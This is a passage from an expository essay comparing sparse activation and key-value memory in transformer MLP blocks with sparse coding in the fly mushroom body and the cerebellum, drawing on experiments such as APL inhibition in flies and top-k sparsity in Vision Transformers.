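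Calcium imaging adds to the uncertainty. It can miss isolated spikes, which would make the layer look too sparse. But calcium also enters a granule cell when mossy fibres excite it, so the cell may light up without spiking, which would make the layer look too dense. Sylvester and colleagues tested for this by stimulating the granule cells' axons to make the cells spike, with and without drugs that block synaptic input. The signals in the cell bodies were about as strong with the drugs as without them, which suggests that they came mostly from spikes. But since these spikes began in the axon, the test can't rule out signals from mossy fibre input that is too weak to cause a spike.

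The signal also fades slowly. In these fish it took about 1.7 seconds to fall to 37% of its peak, so cells that fire a second apart can appear to be active together. This matters because granule cells can respond one after another. *Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network* reports patterns in zebrafish granule cells that unfold over many seconds.

The samples are also small compared with the number of granule cell axons that cross the dendrites of each Purkinje cell. In mice, that number is about 100,000, according to *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation*, so a sample of 543 cells would be about half a percent of it.

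### A token, a puff of odour and a threshold

T5-Base has a coding level of 2.7%, Nemotron-H-8B 7.3% and the fly 5–10%. These figures look alike, but they count different things.

A hidden neuron has one activation per token, whereas Turner and colleagues counted a Kenyon cell as active if it responded at any time in a two-second window. Far fewer cells fire at the same instant. Responding α/β cells fired about two spikes per odour, and α′/β′ cells about five. If 120 cells (6% of 2,000) each fired three spikes, spread evenly over the two seconds, about four cells would fire in any 20 milliseconds. If all 360 spikes fell within the half-second puff, about 14 cells would, which is still under 1% of the 2,000 cells. Longer windows would raise the figure for a transformer too. If neurons were active independently of one another and from token to token, about a quarter of T5-Base's hidden neurons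 would be active at least once in ten tokens. The right window for the fly depends on how long its output neurons and synapses sum their inputs.

The thresholds for counting a cell as active also differ. A spike threshold works somewhat like ReLU, since weak input produces no output. Turner and colleagues found that every Kenyon cell's voltage changed in response to at least one odour, although few cells spiked. But they then applied a second, statistical threshold to decide which spikes counted as a response. T5-Base needs no such step, because any activation above zero counts and the same text always produces the same activations. Its 2.7% is therefore probably best compared with the single-trial figure of about 12%, rather than the 5–10% for reliable cells.

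Critical sparsity, the measure for SiLU models, is further from both because it depends on how much the model's accuracy falls. The equivalent test in a fly would be to silence its weakest Kenyon cells until it began to choose the wrong odour, which none of these recordings included.

The choice of inputs matters most for lifetime sparseness. Li and colleagues ran enough text through T5-Base to measure even its most rarely active neurons. In a test with ten odours, a Kenyon cell that responds to 1% of all odours has a 90% chance of responding to none of them. We therefore can't tell from the fly data whether Kenyon cells, like T5-Base's neurons, include a long tail of rarely active units. The average coding level depends less on which odours are tested, since natural smells gave much the same result as single chemicals. But the flies in these experiments smelled one odour at a time, with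 more than 20 seconds between puffs, whereas a transformer processes each token in a passage together with all the text before it.

### Active units per input channel

Even if all these measurements were equivalent, the same percentage could describe very different codes, because the layers differ in how much wider they are than their inputs. The number of active units per input channel is

$$\frac{\text{active units}}{\text{input channels}} = \text{coding level} \times \text{expansion ratio}.$$

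In T5-Base, 2.7% of MLP neurons are active at once and the expansion ratio is 4, so there are about 0.1 active neurons per input dimension (83 neurons for 768 dimensions). A fly with 2,000 Kenyon cells and 51 glomeruli has an expansion ratio of about 39. At a coding level of 5–10%, 100 to 200 of its Kenyon cells are active, or two to four per glomerulus.

The exact counts make little difference. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* gives 54 glomeruli instead of 51, and *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that 8% of Kenyon cells receive mainly visual input, so they should be left out when counting responses to smell. Counting each of the roughly 130 projection neurons as a separate channel matters more, but still leaves about one active Kenyon cell per channel.

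| Layer | Input channels | Coding level | Active units | Active units per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 768 | 2.7% | 83 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 4,096 | 7.3% | 1,560 | 0.38 |
| Fly, counting glomeruli | 51 | 5–10% | 100–200 | 2–4 |
| Fly, counting projection neurons | 130 | 5–10% | 100–200 | 0.8–1.5 |
| Cat cerebellum, if as sparse as T5-Base | 7,000 | 2.7% (assumed) | 5,400 | 0.8 |
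| Cat cerebellum, if a third of cells are active | 7,000 | 33% (assumed) | 67,000 | 9.5 |

Comparing active neurons per input dimension instead of coding level changes which models most resemble the fly. A gated block with an expansion ratio of three that needs half of its hidden neurons has a coding level of 50%, far above the fly's. But it has 1.5 active neurons per input dimension, which is much closer to the fly's value than T5-Base's is.

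An odour activates 59% of the projection neurons that provide the mushroom body's input, about 77 of 130, and 6% of the Kenyon cells, about 120 of 2,000. Here too, the number of active cells rises even though the percentage falls about tenfold.

The number of active units per input channel also limits how much of the input they can preserve. For one token, T5-Base's active neurons give 83 linear equations (one dot product each) in 768 unknowns, far too few to recover the input. The inactive neurons add only that their dot products were not positive. Later layers can still use the original vector because the residual stream carries it past the block. The fly's output neurons depend on the Kenyon cells for odour information, and the 100 to 200 active cells outnumber the 51 glomeruli. In principle, their activity could be enough to work out how strongly every glomerulus was responding, but the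 estimate would be rough because each cell fires only a few spikes and responses vary so much between trials.

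## What silences most units, and what happens when that is changed

A hidden neuron in a plain MLP block is silent when its own dot product with the input is negative, regardless of what the other hidden neurons do. Training makes most of these dot products negative for any one token. Kenyon cells are silent partly because each needs several inputs at once to fire, and partly because one large neuron inhibits them when many become active. When researchers block that neuron, more Kenyon cells respond to each odour, and flies become worse at learning to tell similar odours apart. With transformers, researchers have mostly tried to increase sparsity instead, by letting only the most active hidden neurons stay on. Some of these models are about as accurate as ordinary ones and slightly more robust to noise.

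### Sparsity from random data

Li and colleagues examined the dot products in BERT, an early Google language model. These were centred on zero at the start of training, but their average soon fell below zero, so ReLU turned more and more of them into zeros. The same shift appeared with GELU, which suggests that smooth functions prevent exact zeros but not the drift towards negative values. With tanh, which turns strongly negative inputs into strongly negative outputs, the model did not become sparse and was less accurate.

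One natural explanation for the drift is that the data is sparse. A photograph shows only a few of the many things that photographs can show, so a network with a detector for each would have few active detectors at a time. Li and colleagues tested this explanation and two related ones on Vision Transformers. In each test, they removed one possible source of sparsity from the training data and checked whether activity stayed near its starting level of 50%.

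Researchers tested whether labels make a model sparse by imposing structure on the images. They replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels in a set of 14 million images with random ones. Up to 70%, the more labels they replaced, the sparser the model became. With entirely random labels, the first five layers were sparser than in normal training and the other seven were denser, but every layer still had under 10% of its neurons active.

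Next they replaced every image with random pixels, which contain no edges, objects or other structure for a neuron to detect. The first four layers became sparser than with real images and the last few became denser, but every layer again stayed under 10% active.

The remaining possibility was that the model had more neurons than it needed to memorise its training set, and the spare ones stayed silent. To test this, Li and colleagues generated a new random image and a new random label for every training example, so no pair was repeated and there was nothing to memorise. This change had the largest effect, with about 10–20% of the neurons in the middle layers active, which is well above the normal level for those layers but still far below 50%.

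Li and colleagues got a more extreme result in a smaller experiment. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on an endless supply of random images, each randomly given one of ten labels. Accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing, and the share of active neurons fell close to zero. This makes sense because when the images don't help predict the labels, the best output is the same for every image, and a neuron that responds to only some images adds error. Very low activity can therefore mean that a layer has learned nothing.

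Since a model trained on random pixels is about as sparse as one trained on photographs, we can't conclude from sparsity alone that a layer has found sparse features in the world. The active neurons in a model trained on real data may still be meaningful, but testing this requires looking at which inputs they respond to, not just counting zeros. Li and colleagues ran these tests on image models, so applying the result to language models is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one because the type of data seemed to matter little.

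### Why the first training steps reduce activity

If the data don't explain the sparsity, the training process might. Li and colleagues support this with a theorem about a network whose last step is $f(x) = V\sigma(p)$. Here $p$ is the list of dot products that the earlier layers produce, $\sigma$ is ReLU, and the columns $v_i$ of $V$ are the neurons' output vectors, which start out random. The theorem states that for any active neuron $i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $p_i$ is positive on average:

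$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right] > 0 \quad \text{whenever } p_i > 0 .$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it tends to lower $p_i$.

The proof is short when the loss is the squared error, $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x) - y\|^2$, where $y$ is the target. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = (f(x) - y)\cdot v_i = \sigma(p_i)\,\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(p_j)\, v_j \cdot v_i - y \cdot v_i .$$

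When we average over the random choice of $V$, the sum disappears because different output vectors are uncorrelated. The last term disappears because $v_i$ has mean zero and doesn't depend on $y$. The remaining term, $p_i\,\mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2$, is positive.

An untrained neuron's output vector points in a random direction, as likely to be away from the target as towards it. Adding a random vector to the output increases the squared error on average, so lowering the neuron's activation reduces that error. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, under slightly stronger assumptions about $V$. Neither proof depends on what the inputs or targets are, which is consistent with the experiments on random data.

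But the theorem applies only to the start of training. The first update adjusts $V$ to fit the targets, so $v_i$ and $y$ are no longer independent, and the last term no longer averages to zero. A neuron whose output vector now points towards the target can reduce the loss by becoming more active. The theorem also covers only the layer just before the output, whereas T5-Base has 24 MLP blocks with attention between them. It predicts that active neurons become weaker, but not that they end up below zero. It gives a reason why activity falls early in training, but not why it then stays low.

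### Flat minima

A more recent line of theory is meant to cover the whole of training and starts from the idea of a flat minimum, a set of weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. Many researchers believe that the noise from training on small random batches drives a model out of sharp minima and into flat ones. Many neurons might be silent in a flat minimum because a ReLU neuron whose input is well below zero still outputs zero when its input weights change a little. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) presents sparsity as a necessary step towards robustness against small changes in a model's weights and hidden features. In a well-trained model, this robustness is approximately the same as flatness.

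Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turn this into an exact equation. For a single token in a ReLU block, write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$. If the neuron is active, the gradient of the loss with respect to its input weights is $x$ multiplied by $\partial \ell/\partial a_i$. If it is silent, the gradient is zero. The squared gradient for the whole input matrix $K$ is therefore a sum over the active neurons only, and averaging over the training examples gives

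$$\text{average number of active neurons} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_K \ell\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x\|^2\,(\partial \ell/\partial a_i)^2 \;\big|\; a_i > 0\,\big]} .$$

For cross-entropy loss, Peng and colleagues show that the numerator equals a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. They call this measure augmented flatness, and lower values mean a flatter loss. The denominator increases with the length of the input vectors and with how strongly the loss depends on each active neuron.

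This equation holds at every point in training, even for random weights, so it can't by itself explain why activity falls. The fall depends on how the numerator and denominator change. Peng and colleagues measured both in a Vision Transformer and found that they rose during training, with the denominator rising faster. By this measure, the loss became more sharply curved as the model became sparser, which is not what the simple explanation based on flat minima would suggest. Peng and colleagues have no theory of why the two quantities change this way.

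ReLU is flat exactly where its output is zero, so we can't tell from ReLU networks whether training favours zero output or flatness. Peng and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on small images using activation functions whose flat stretch lies at a value other than zero. In most MLP blocks, at least 70% of the neurons ended up on the flat stretch, where their output was nonzero but didn't respond to small changes in the input. Training therefore seems to favour insensitive neurons, and ReLU neurons are silent because ReLU's flat stretch is at zero. The evidence is limited to one kind of model and one small dataset, and Peng and colleagues modified the model to strengthen the effect.

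They also used the theory to design sparser models, with a new activation function, extra trainable offsets on the block's inputs and a lower limit on how far the model can shrink those inputs. In a Vision Transformer, the share of active neurons on test images fell from 8.7% to 5.5%, and accuracy from 77.4% to 76.8%. In T5-Base, the share fell from 29.9% to 18.0%, with a slightly lower loss. The share in their unmodified T5-Base was about ten times the 2.7% in Li and colleagues' model, although both groups trained for 100,000 steps. Details of training evidently have a large effect on sparsity, even when the architecture is nominally the same.

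### Thresholds and inhibition in the brain

A Kenyon cell has a fairly high firing threshold, so several of its roughly seven inputs must be active together to make it spike. In the recordings by Turner and colleagues, an odour activated 59% of projection neurons. If each of a Kenyon cell's seven inputs were independently active 59% of the time, all seven would be active together 2.5% of the time, and at least six would be active 15% of the time. The measured coding level of 6% lies between these two figures.

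The same calculation shows why a fixed threshold isn't enough. If every Kenyon cell needed six active inputs to fire, an odour that activates 40% of the projection neurons would activate 2% of the Kenyon cells, and one that activates 80% would activate 58%. Real inputs vary in strength rather than being on or off, but more detailed models have the same problem. In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) note that with a threshold alone, model Kenyon cells are sparsely active only in a narrow range between silence and indiscriminate firing.

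Inhibition from the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron steadies the code. Each side of the fly's brain has one APL neuron, which branches throughout the mushroom body. Lin and colleagues showed that it forms a feedback loop with the Kenyon cells. When they activated the Kenyon cells artificially, APL became active, and when they blocked the Kenyon cells' output, APL stopped responding to odours. Activating APL almost completely suppressed the Kenyon cells' responses to odours, while blocking it greatly increased them. An odour that excites more Kenyon cells therefore causes more inhibition of all of them.

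Lin and colleagues concluded that this inhibition runs from all Kenyon cells to all Kenyon cells, because blocking the output of any one class had little effect. But *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* found that activity in one part of APL inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more than distant ones, so the neuron can work somewhat like several smaller ones. APL also evens out responses in the calyx, where Kenyon cells receive input from projection neurons, according to *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (Prisco, Deimel and colleagues, 2021).

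Over longer periods, the Kenyon cells themselves adapt. Parnas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers kept APL artificially active for four days, and the mushroom body compensated by weakening inhibition and strengthening excitation. But Kenyon cells don't adjust to a complete loss of inhibition, and when researchers gave them more inputs than normal, the cells became more active and the flies became worse at telling similar odours apart.

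In the cerebellum, Golgi cells have a role similar to APL's. Mossy fibres and the granule cells' own parallel fibres excite them, and they inhibit granule cells at the claws where mossy fibre input arrives. Marr and Albus proposed that this inhibition keeps the number of active granule cells within limits. Each granule cell has only four inputs, so a small change in its effective threshold would greatly change how often it fires. If each mossy fibre were active half the time, independently of the others, a granule cell that needed all four inputs would fire 6% of the time, and one that needed at least three would fire 31% of the time. Although this is only an illustration, a modest change in inhibition could take the layer from the sparse activity theorists expected to the dense activity some recordings show.

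Transformers can handle strong inputs without an equivalent of the APL neuron because their weights can be negative. Projection neurons only excite Kenyon cells, so stronger input pushes every Kenyon cell closer to firing, and something else has to limit their activity. In a transformer, an input channel can excite one hidden neuron and inhibit another. In a block without offsets, such as T5's, doubling the input doubles every dot product without changing its sign, so the same neurons stay active.

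Sparsity doesn't depend on useful features in either the fly or models trained on random pixels. In the fly, random wiring, a high threshold and shared inhibition produce a sparse response to almost any pattern of input. Certain channels that respond to food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance predicts, so the wiring has some structure, but a low coding level alone wouldn't reveal it.

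### Blocking inhibition in flies

To find out whether sparse activity matters for behaviour, Lin and colleagues blocked APL and tested what flies could learn. They used a protein that stops neurons from releasing chemical signals above about 30 °C. Their genetic method randomly produced flies with this protein in neither, one or both of their two APL neurons. They trained and tested each fly in its own small chamber, then dissected all 694 flies to see which APL neurons carried the protein. The flies were otherwise genetically the same, so those without the protein in either APL neuron were a good control group.

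Each fly smelled one odour for a minute while receiving electric shocks. Five minutes later, it could choose between that odour and another. The similar pair was two mixtures of the same two fruity chemicals, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. The dissimilar pair was the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone, which excites the fly's smell receptors only weakly.

Imaging showed that blocking APL made more Kenyon cells respond to the two mixtures and made the patterns for the two more alike. The response to δ-decalactone hardly changed, probably because such a weak odour causes little inhibition. Its pattern stayed as distinct from that of the 4:1 mixture as before.

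The effect on learning depended on how much the patterns for the two odours overlapped. With both APL neurons blocked, flies learned the dissimilar pair as well as control flies did, but they were worse at learning the similar pair. The difference appeared only at the temperature that activates the block. With one APL neuron blocked, the impairment was slight and not statistically significant. Flies learned the dissimilar pair normally even though the response to its punished odour was also less sparse than normal. Lin and colleagues conclude that sparse coding matters only to the extent that it keeps the patterns for different odours distinct.

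Blocking APL might impair learning in some way unrelated to sparse coding. Ruling this out would require directly activating chosen sets of Kenyon cells that vary in size and overlap, which was not possible at the time of the study. However, learning was normal for dissimilar odours, which is evidence against a general learning problem.

When Lin and colleagues only reduced APL's ability to make its inhibitory chemical, Kenyon cell responses rose slightly but stayed as sparse as before. Earlier studies using similar methods had found better learning. Lin and colleagues suggest that slightly more activity makes a memory easier to retrieve, while much more makes the patterns overlap. In fly larvae, *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that silencing APL impaired learning even when the larvae only had to associate an odour with sugar and didn't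 seem to need to tell odours apart. This may be because they still have to distinguish the odour from its background.

### Forcing a transformer to be sparser

Li and colleagues instead lowered the coding level of a Vision Transformer. After ReLU, their top-k model keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input vector and sets the rest to zero, both during and after training. With $k = 128$, at most 4.2% of the 3,072 hidden neurons in a layer can be active, compared with an average of 5.7% in the ordinary model.

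A separate experiment did not fix the number of active neurons but added a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of all activations. The table gives the results on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The noise rows show accuracy on test images with three kinds of added noise. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

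| Measure | Ordinary | Top-128 | Penalty 0.001 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons active | 5.67% | at most 4.2% | 5.39% | 4.52% | 3.34% | 1.60% |
| Accuracy | 74.85% | 74.83% | 75.03% | 74.98% | 74.55% | 73.21% |
| Accuracy, 40% of training labels wrong | 59.44% | 62.13% | – | – | – | – |
| Accuracy, 80% of training labels wrong | 25.35% | 30.80% | – | – | – | – |
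| Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% | 42.42% | 42.78% | 41.90% | 40.26% |
| Impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% | 40.57% | 41.11% | 40.30% | 38.01% |
| Shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% | 41.33% | 41.48% | 40.44% | 38.95% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% | 7.75% | 6.86% | 6.28% | 6.34% |

The top-128 model is as accurate as the ordinary one on clean images and 2 to 3 percentage points better on noisy ones. Its advantage is largest when most training labels are wrong. With 80% wrong labels, the ordinary model's test accuracy began to fall about 45,000 steps into training, as it memorised the errors, while the top-128 model kept improving to the end.

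However, the results with the penalty suggest that the share of neurons that are active isn't the main reason for the gains on noisy images. The weakest penalty barely changed that share, from 5.67% to 5.39%, yet accuracy under Gaussian noise rose by almost 3 points, about as much as in the top-128 model. Reducing the share to 1.60% brought a smaller gain and lowered accuracy on clean images. The gains may come from weaker activations in general, or from some other effect of restraining the model during training. When Li and colleagues penalised the squares of the activations, which affects large activations most, the gains were smaller. They take this as a sign that suppressing small activations matters more.

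### How far the two experiments are comparable

Both experiments changed how many units respond to an input and then measured performance. In both, the less sparse system did worse on one task but about the same on an easier or more standard one. The results are similar, but they may not demonstrate the same principle.

But the two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues showed that when APL was blocked, the patterns for similar odours overlapped more and flies had trouble telling exactly those odours apart. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and tolerance of noise, not whether similar images activated more distinct sets of neurons. ImageNet has many similar classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog, so one might expect their top-k rule to improve accuracy if it helped in the way that APL does. Yet overall accuracy on clean images was the same to within 0.02 points.

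The interventions also differed in how much of the network could adapt. The flies grew up with working APL neurons, which were blocked starting about 15 minutes before the experiment. The Kenyon cells' output synapses could still learn during the block, but the rest of the circuit had almost no time to adjust. Li and colleagues trained each transformer under its constraint from the beginning, so every weight could adapt. A closer equivalent to the fly experiment would be to make a trained transformer denser, for example by adding a constant to each dot product so that more neurons become active, then retrain only the output weights and test whether the model confuses similar inputs in particular.

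Another difference is that Kenyon cells respond unreliably, while hidden neurons in a transformer have no such noise. Parnas and colleagues point out that an extremely sparse code would make this a bigger problem for the fly, which could miss an odour if one of a handful of cells failed to fire. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the noise was in the images or the training labels, and sparsity may protect against those for different reasons.

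### Models trained for sparse activation

Engineers who want exact zeros in a recent language model's activations usually have to build them in. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues at Google, 2025) replaced the MLP and attention layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and trained the modified model on the same data with the same procedure as the original. About 8% of the 13,824 hidden neurons in each MLP block (1,106) are active for any one token.

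The block selects these neurons before doing most of its computation. It uses 1,024 of the 2,304 input dimensions to compute a rough score for each hidden neuron. It then subtracts a threshold from all the scores and sets any that fall below zero to zero. The threshold is

$$\theta = \text{mean} + \text{standard deviation} \times Q(1 - k/d),$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the scores for the current token, $k/d$ is the desired share of active neurons, and $Q$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. For 8%, $Q$ is about 1.4. Only the neurons that remain need the other input dimensions and their output weights.

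This threshold resembles APL more than anything in an ordinary MLP block does. It depends on the activity of the whole layer and applies equally to every neuron, so if all the scores rise together, the threshold rises with them and about the same number of neurons stay on. The main difference is that the Spark Transformer calculates its threshold before any hidden neuron becomes active, whereas APL responds to Kenyon cells that are already firing.

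The Spark Transformer scored nearly as well as the original Gemma 2 on standard tests. It also limits each token's attention to at most 256 other tokens. Together, this limit and the sparse MLP layers reduce the computation per token by a factor of 2.5, and the model generated text up to 1.79 times as fast on CPUs.

How a model chooses its active neurons seems to matter, as well as how many it keeps. Chong You and colleagues also trained versions of Gemma 2 with simpler changes, for a sixth of the usual time. A version with ReLU and a version that applied a top-k rule to the ordinary block, also keeping 8% of the neurons, both had clearly higher loss than one with the Spark MLP block. Li and colleagues had found almost no drop in performance from top-k, but their models used ReLU and were already sparse, so the rule had much less to remove.

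Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025, also uses sparse activation, which Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation lists among the model's new features. For the larger version, the settings in the Gemma documentation's *Gemma3n E4B* entry specify 95% sparsity in the first ten of 35 layers and impose no sparsity on the other 25. About 5% of the hidden neurons in those first ten layers are active, which is close to the fraction of Kenyon cells active in a fly.

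## Keys, values and the learned readout

Many researchers describe an MLP block as a memory. A hidden neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain inputs, and its output weights are a value that the neuron adds to the residual stream when the key matches. This describes the arithmetic well, but most values don't contain a recognisable answer, and researchers have had difficulty finding particular facts in particular neurons. The classic theories of the cerebellum and the mushroom body can be described in the same terms, but in those circuits the wiring mostly fixes the keys and a teaching signal changes the values, whereas backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, changes both.

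### Reading the block as a memory

A key-value memory compares an input with every stored key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the stored values. The MLP block does almost the same with $f(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i$, where each $k_i$ is a key, each $v_i$ is a value, and the activation $\sigma(k_i \cdot x)$ is the weight. The activations don't have to add up to one, so the output is a weighted sum rather than an average, and a strong match with one key doesn't reduce the weights of the other values.

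Others had already noticed this similarity when Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) published *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which investigated what the memories contain. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 ReLU neurons in each layer, and randomly chose ten neurons per layer. For each one, they searched all the prefixes (opening stretches) of every sentence in the training text and kept the 25 that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 prefixes.

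Each of the 160 neurons had at least one such pattern, and the average was 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of the stretches fitted a pattern. In the first nine layers, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word, while topics were more common from layer 10 up. For example, one neuron in the first layer was most active on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer was most active on text about TV shows.

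However, these are the top 25 stretches out of about 100 million. A neuron active for 10% of tokens is active about ten million times in that text, and its top 25 may not resemble the rest. A useful control would collect the top stretches for a random direction in the input space, since these might well share a last word too.

Geva and colleagues interpreted the values by multiplying each one by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every word. They checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that followed the neuron's top stretch of text. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose from layer 11 and reached 3.5%. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 words would match 0.0004% of the time. But that baseline treats all words as equally likely, and guessing "the" every time would be right about 5% of the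 time in ordinary English. The clearest evidence comes from the 100 values that most strongly favoured a single word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the favoured word followed at least one of the neuron's top 50 stretches. One value favoured "part", which followed 92% of its neuron's top 50 stretches.

For any one input, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons were active, far more than in T5-Base, although both models use ReLU. The block's output was usually a blend of the active neurons' values. In every layer, for at least 68% of inputs, the output's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value. The exceptions were often easy cases, in which the next word was a common one such as "of" or the text so far was under five tokens long.

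The residual stream combines predictions further, because each MLP block adds its output to what is already there. The stream's top-ranked word usually stayed the same after this addition. When it changed, the new top word was rarely the block's own top word, and was more often a third word that had ranked first in neither. So an MLP block works more by summing hundreds of weak contributions than by looking up a single entry.

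### Looking for facts in single neurons

If the block is a memory, one might hope to find the neurons that store a given fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, review the best-known attempts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues traced facts such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" to between two and five hidden neurons each, mostly in the top layers. They scored each neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its actual value $a_i$ and adding up the effect on $P$, the probability of the right answer:

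$$\text{score}_i = a_i \int_0^1 P'(\gamma a_i)\, d\gamma = P(a_i) - P(0).$$

If all the other neurons are held fixed, the score is how far the probability falls when this neuron is switched off. Dai and colleagues found that switching off the top-scoring neurons made the right answer less likely and left the probabilities of most other words unchanged. In the same year, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall a fact and that attention near the top copies it into the answer. Their method, ROME, changes a fact by changing MLP weights.

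The edits often failed to carry over to related facts. A study that Niu and colleagues cite found that edited facts survived rewording about 90% of the time, but that the model drew the right consequences only about half the time. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from Dublin to Harvard, the model should also change the city where that person studied. ROME failed two further tests that Niu and colleagues added. A model edited to name Rome as the capital of Canada should also answer "Canada" when asked which country Rome is the capital of, and an edited fact about toothache should also apply to "tooth pain".

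Niu and colleagues also ran Dai and colleagues' search on grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a word such as "this" or "those" agrees with its noun. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The search therefore finds neurons for grammatical number as readily as for capital cities. They conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge. Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge", but the failed edits show a practical limit under either definition.

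The neurons may not be specific to their facts either. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the search on 20 prompts in layer 11 of a model with 3,072 hidden neurons per layer. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Switching off a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. This is consistent with the equation above, which covers one neuron at a time, because the combined effect of 20 neurons need not equal the sum of their individual effects. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons make function words more likely and that attention supplies the facts. The experiment covers only one layer, so the middle layers may still store facts, as Meng and colleagues proposed.

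Other work suggests that facts are spread out. According to *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), several separate sets of neurons can store the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) describes how some researchers have moved from looking for facts in single neurons to looking for them in circuits that include attention. This is compatible with the key-value description, which only requires each neuron to contribute something when its key matches.

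### What most values do

By 2026, the description had become standard. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for understanding and controlling language models, defines a neuron as a pair of key weights and value weights. Researchers agree less about what these pairs do.

*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) examined every hidden neuron in three language models with 405 million parameters. About one in twelve clearly changed the scores for the next word, and most of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten had little direct effect on the scores but changed which keys matched in later layers. Multiplying a value by the output matrix, as Geva and colleagues did, is therefore informative for only a small minority of neurons, which would explain why they found almost no agreement in the lower layers.

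In about 83% of neurons, the value also pointed away from the direction that activates the neuron, so adding it to the residual stream weakened the signal that the key had matched. Oh and colleagues have no explanation for this. It is odd behavior for a memory, and easier to explain if many neurons process a signal and partly remove it from the stream.

Interpretability scores don't establish what the values hold. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared hidden neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts. In one test, a simple classifier predicted properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from either the neurons or the autoencoder units. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, its accuracy was 83% with hidden neurons and 85%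 with the autoencoder. It was still 80% with a randomly initialised transformer, so most of the score doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

Some researchers instead design MLP blocks to work more like a memory. *MemoryLLM* (2026) trains MLP blocks directly on the vector for each token, without any context, so a given token always produces the same output. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) uses a separate gating network to pick eight neurons at a time from a very large pool, and the neurons have no nonlinearity. Schug's largest models use under 0.1% of their MLP parameters for each token and predict text better than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. In a small model trained on children's stories, Schug found that the selected neurons have a causal role in recalling facts.

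### Fixed keys and a teaching signal

In the theories of Marr and Albus, a granule cell's claws are its key, and the strengths of its synapses onto Purkinje cells are its value. A climbing fibre's teaching signal changes the values of the active granule cells. Marr expected these synapses to strengthen, while Albus expected them to weaken. Later experiments found weakening, though strengthening also happens.

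In the mushroom body, a Kenyon cell's key is the set of projection neurons it samples, and its value is its set of synapses onto output neurons. Parnas and colleagues explain that dopamine spreads through a whole compartment and reaches the synapses of every Kenyon cell there, active or not. Only the active cells' synapses weaken, so the matching keys alone determine which synapses change. If a second odour activates some of the same Kenyon cells, part of the memory carries over to it. Synapses weaken when the cell fires before the dopamine arrives and strengthen when it fires afterwards. An MLP block has no counterpart to this dependence on timing.

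Backpropagation has a similar rule for values but a different one for keys. Let $\ell$ be the loss, $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$, and $\delta = \partial \ell/\partial f$ the error signal at the block's output. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i} = a_i\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k_i} = \sigma'(k_i \cdot x)\,(v_i \cdot \delta)\,x .$$

A value changes in proportion to the neuron's activity multiplied by an error signal. A synapse between a granule cell and a Purkinje cell could follow nearly the same rule, because the Purkinje cell receives both the granule cell's activity and the climbing fibre's signal. Bricken and colleagues note that it is an open question whether climbing fibres carry an error or the target itself.

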